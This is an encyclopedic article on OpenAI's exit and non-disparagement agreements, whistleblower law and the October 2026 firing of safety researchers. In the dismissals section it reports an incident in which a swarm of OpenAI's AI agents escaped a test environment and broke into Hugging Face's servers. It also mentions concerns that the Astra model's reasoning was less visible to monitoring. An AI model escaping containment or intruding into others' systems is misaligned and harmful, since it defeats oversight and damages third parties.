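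OpenAI had sometimes let current employees donate vested equity to charity, which brings tax advantages, but had indicated that former employees would probably not be able to do so. Barnes had been unable to donate units and instead made a binding pledge in 2021 to give away 80 percent of any equity. The June policy did not settle the question of donations, but OpenAI's equity team later emailed that both current and former employees with eligible shares could donate, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

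### The cancellation clauses after 2024

No amended version of the Aestas agreement appears to have become public. OpenAI's June 2024 promise to revise its documents concerned forced buyouts at fair market value and did not mention sections 7.5(c) and 7.5(d), the two cancellation clauses.

The memo of 23 May is broad enough to cover both sections, since OpenAI said without conditions that it would not cancel vested units. But OpenAI's Aestas agreement gives the power to cancel units to Aestas, a separate legal entity, and the memo did not amend that agreement. Because the contract still allowed cancellation, a former employee would have had to contest it by relying on OpenAI's promise. People who left after May 2024 had a weaker written assurance, because the memo was addressed to people who had already left. They could point to the public statement that OpenAI "never will take away vested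 equity".

OpenAI reorganised its corporate structure on 28 October 2025. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the for-profit business and held a stake in it worth about $130 billion. The detailed terms that have governed employees' vested equity since then do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI deleted the old cancellation clauses, carried them into new contracts or replaced them with something narrower.

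### Anthropic's change

Anthropic reviewed its own contracts soon after the OpenAI reports. In a public post in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had routinely put them into severance agreements and some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June because, he wrote, their routine use conflicted with its mission.

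Anthropic said that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement term could now disclose it, and that it would not enforce the term against people raising safety concerns about the company. This was narrower than OpenAI's release, which covered all subjects. McCandlish expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A reader who had seen some of the agreements objected that they had plainly forbidden it. McCandlish answered that Anthropic did not deny having offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that people were now free to discuss them. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would keep honouring mutual agreements.

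## What the episode changed for safety whistleblowers

US law mostly protects employees who report illegal conduct. A researcher who believes that OpenAI is testing a dangerous model too hastily may have nothing illegal to report, because few laws govern how companies test AI. The remaining option is public criticism, which OpenAI's exit contract prohibited until May 2024 for anyone who signed it, even if the criticism was accurate and revealed no secrets.

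Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Protections for private-sector workers generally depend on the kind of wrongdoing, and most state laws, with New York an exception, cover only reports of legal violations. According to the paper, Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign the release, and the law gave him little protection.

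OpenAI's memo of 23 May 2024 released most former employees from the contractual ban on criticism, but it could not fix the gap in legal protection for whistleblowers.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Kokotajlo and Hilton signed by name. Six of the OpenAI signatories signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there.

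The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They considered ordinary whistleblower protection insufficient because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. In the letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted, they asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
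- It will set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

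OpenAI had already conceded most of what they asked on non-disparagement, although it kept agreements that were mutual. The demand about confidential information went much further. A company that accepted it would let employees decide, as a last resort, whether a danger was serious enough to justify revealing secrets. An employee could misjudge the danger or reveal something useful to a competitor. But if the company alone decides what to disclose, it can hide evidence of its own failures.

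OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important. It pointed to its anonymous staff hotline and new safety committee, but did not commit to the four principles. The signatories wanted employees to be able to raise concerns with someone independent of the company, which a company hotline does not provide.

Platformer observed that the group accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. This makes the accusation hard to assess, but the signatories may still have had evidence, since the confidentiality duty they were complaining about would have stopped them from publishing it.

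### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US investor-protection law. In a letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler, they said the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the government. They asked the SEC to inspect the agreements, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make it tell current and former staff about their rights.

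The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the agency. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a report breaks the rule. The SEC can also act against the wording of a contract without showing that it stopped anyone from reporting. The rule applies to private companies such as OpenAI.

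The whistleblowers made four main allegations about OpenAI's agreements. The general release that Vox published supports some of them better than others:

| Allegation | What the published release provided |
|---|---|
| The non-disparagement clause had no exception for reports to the SEC | Paragraph 14 has no such exception, but paragraph 5 allows employees to give information to any state or federal agency |
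| Staff needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities | Paragraph 12 requires written consent for disclosures, but paragraph 5 again allows reports to agencies |
| Staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret | Paragraph 10 does require this, subject to exceptions and to paragraph 5 |
| Staff had to give up money meant to reward whistleblowers | Paragraphs 5 and 20 waive some payments and have no exception for SEC awards |

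Paragraph 5 gives OpenAI a strong defence against the first three allegations, because its permission to report applies to the whole release. But the permission may not cover the separate confidentiality agreement that employees signed on joining, which OpenAI kept in force, so a cautious employee could not rely on it. The whistleblowers were also complaining about OpenAI's agreements in general, and other versions may have been worse.

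The allegation about money is harder to judge. When a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC can pay the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects. Under paragraph 20, the employee gives up any further recovery "from OpenAI" for taking part in a government investigation. The SEC pays its awards from its own fund, so on a literal reading the employee could still accept one.

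In paragraph 5, the employee waives "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency or another third party pursues claims on the employee's behalf. The paragraph does not contain the words "from OpenAI". OpenAI could argue that the SEC brings cases for the public, not for the person who sent the tip. A lawyer might accept that distinction, but an employee with seven days to sign could easily conclude that reporting would bring no reward.

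The SEC had already penalised a private company over a similar waiver. In September 2023, the energy and technology company Monolith Resources agreed to pay $225,000 over separation agreements that let employees report to agencies but made them give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI's wording is less explicit, so the Monolith case makes the complaint plausible but does not settle it.

Paragraph 14 of the release may also be an obstacle. It allows employees to obey a valid order from a government agency but requires them to promptly notify OpenAI's HR department of the order in writing. An employee who received an SEC subpoena might therefore have had to alert the company under investigation. Paragraph 5 does not clearly remove that duty, because an employee can notify HR and still give the agency information.

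OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The response did not address the waiver of whistleblower compensation. No SEC finding or penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public.

Even a finding against OpenAI under Rule 21F-17 would have only partly helped safety whistleblowers. The rule concerns securities law, so a researcher worried about a dangerous model would need to connect the danger to something like a misleading statement to investors.

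### The senators' questions and OpenAI's policy

Five US senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 about OpenAI's safety work and its treatment of staff. They asked him to confirm that the company would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked the company to remove other terms it could use to punish critics, such as exclusion from tender offers.

Kwon sent the company's formal reply at the end of July. Altman responded on X at the start of August, writing that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to feel comfortable raising concerns. He said that in May the company had voided its non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, which he said it had never done.

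Altman's claim in the post was stronger than the 23 May memo's, in which OpenAI promised not to cancel units but did not say it had removed its power to do so. A former employee in a dispute could use the post as further evidence that OpenAI had given up that power. But Altman did not mention the exception for mutual non-disparagement or promise that critics could take part in tender offers.

OpenAI later published its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which gives staff several ways to report problems internally, including an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation for reports made in good faith. Employees can also go to government agencies. Because the policy is public, staff and outsiders can hold the company to it. But a promise to respect "protected disclosures" covers only disclosures the law protects, so it may not cover an employee who has a serious concern about a lawful activity.

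### California's SB 53 and the federal bill

California addressed part of that problem in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It took effect in January 2026. An employee can report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. The employee can also report a violation of SB 53. Developers may not retaliate for these reports or use a contract to prevent them.

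The threshold for catastrophic risk is high. Sayidali and colleagues note that it requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that might help someone build a biological weapon could qualify. One that breaks into a company's servers and does limited damage probably would not, although the developer's handling of the incident might violate another part of the law.

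SB 53 also protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who finds evidence of such a risk may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), published by the San Francisco Public Press, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics sought.

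SB 53 also covers only reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to journalists or private safety groups. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about the investigation.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if the danger involves no violation of law and falls short of the catastrophic scale set by SB 53. Employees would have to reasonably believe the danger exists, and they could report it inside the company or to the government.

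The bill would also prevent employees from signing away their rights under it, so a waiver of whistleblowing claims, such as paragraph 6 of OpenAI's general release, would not defeat a claim under the act. It would also bar agreements that force future disputes into arbitration, like the one in paragraph 20 of the release.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contained whistleblower protections. All three were still proposals in August 2026, and none appears to have become law since. Grassley's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless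 Congress passes it first.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of an incident disclosed in July, in which a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also asked METR to investigate, and Korbak was the technical contact for that work, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

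OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) summarised further details from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI reportedly began investigating after a September article about its Astra model, which was said to use a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. The security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of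 passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research, partly through disappearing messages.

The researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". They urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. They also feared that the company might use their dismissals to justify ending or restricting METR's work.

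The three also described the reasons for their dismissals separately. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that IT had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

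Both accounts could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality policy by sharing information for safety reasons. The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He therefore did share some materials, and the disagreement may be over whether he removed enough or had permission. OpenAI could help settle this by describing the information without revealing it. Disappearing messages make the facts harder to establish, but people also use them for ordinary privacy.

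OpenAI's dealings with outside groups complicate the case. It had given METR and Redwood Research six days of access after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). That access would not automatically permit staff to discuss model designs privately with a Redwood researcher. But staff whose work included talking to outside evaluators needed clear rules on what they could share.

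Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote that California whistleblowers are protected from dismissal only when they disclose information to the government, law enforcement or their own company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups, and thought there probably should not be one. He reserved judgement on whether the dismissals were justified because he did not know what the three had shared.

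His point would probably defeat a claim based only on messages to Greenblatt or METR. The researchers might have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI dismissed them for raising concerns internally. The Journal described them as having campaigned inside the company for AI systems to stay open to scrutiny. Under SB 53, an employee must show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A serious breach of confidentiality could meet that test, so the claim would still depend on what the three had shared.

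Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier dispute in which motive was equally hard to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denied.

### Why the 2024 release did not settle the dispute

The non-disparagement clause that OpenAI gave up in 2024 restricted what people said after leaving. Korbak, Balesni and Wang were still employees when they allegedly shared information, and OpenAI accused them of mishandling that information, not of criticising the company. The 2024 release left confidentiality duties in force, so it would not have protected them even if it had covered every OpenAI agreement.

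Dismissals over alleged leaks also predate the reforms. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, a month before Vox reported on the exit papers. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In an account reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he also said HR had given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about the company's security.

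The episode did change how freely people can speak after a dismissal. A week after losing their jobs, Korbak, Balesni and Wang criticised OpenAI under their own names. The old general release would have forbidden much of that criticism. No threat to the researchers' equity appears to have become public. But they could not safely support their case with confidential documents, and OpenAI has not published its evidence either.

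On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They also sent 11 sets of questions with a deadline of 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal.

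The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The employees had raised the concern internally, and the public learned of their warning only after the attack.

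In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations to place outside assessors in the company, although the researchers had feared that their dismissals would end METR's work. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.
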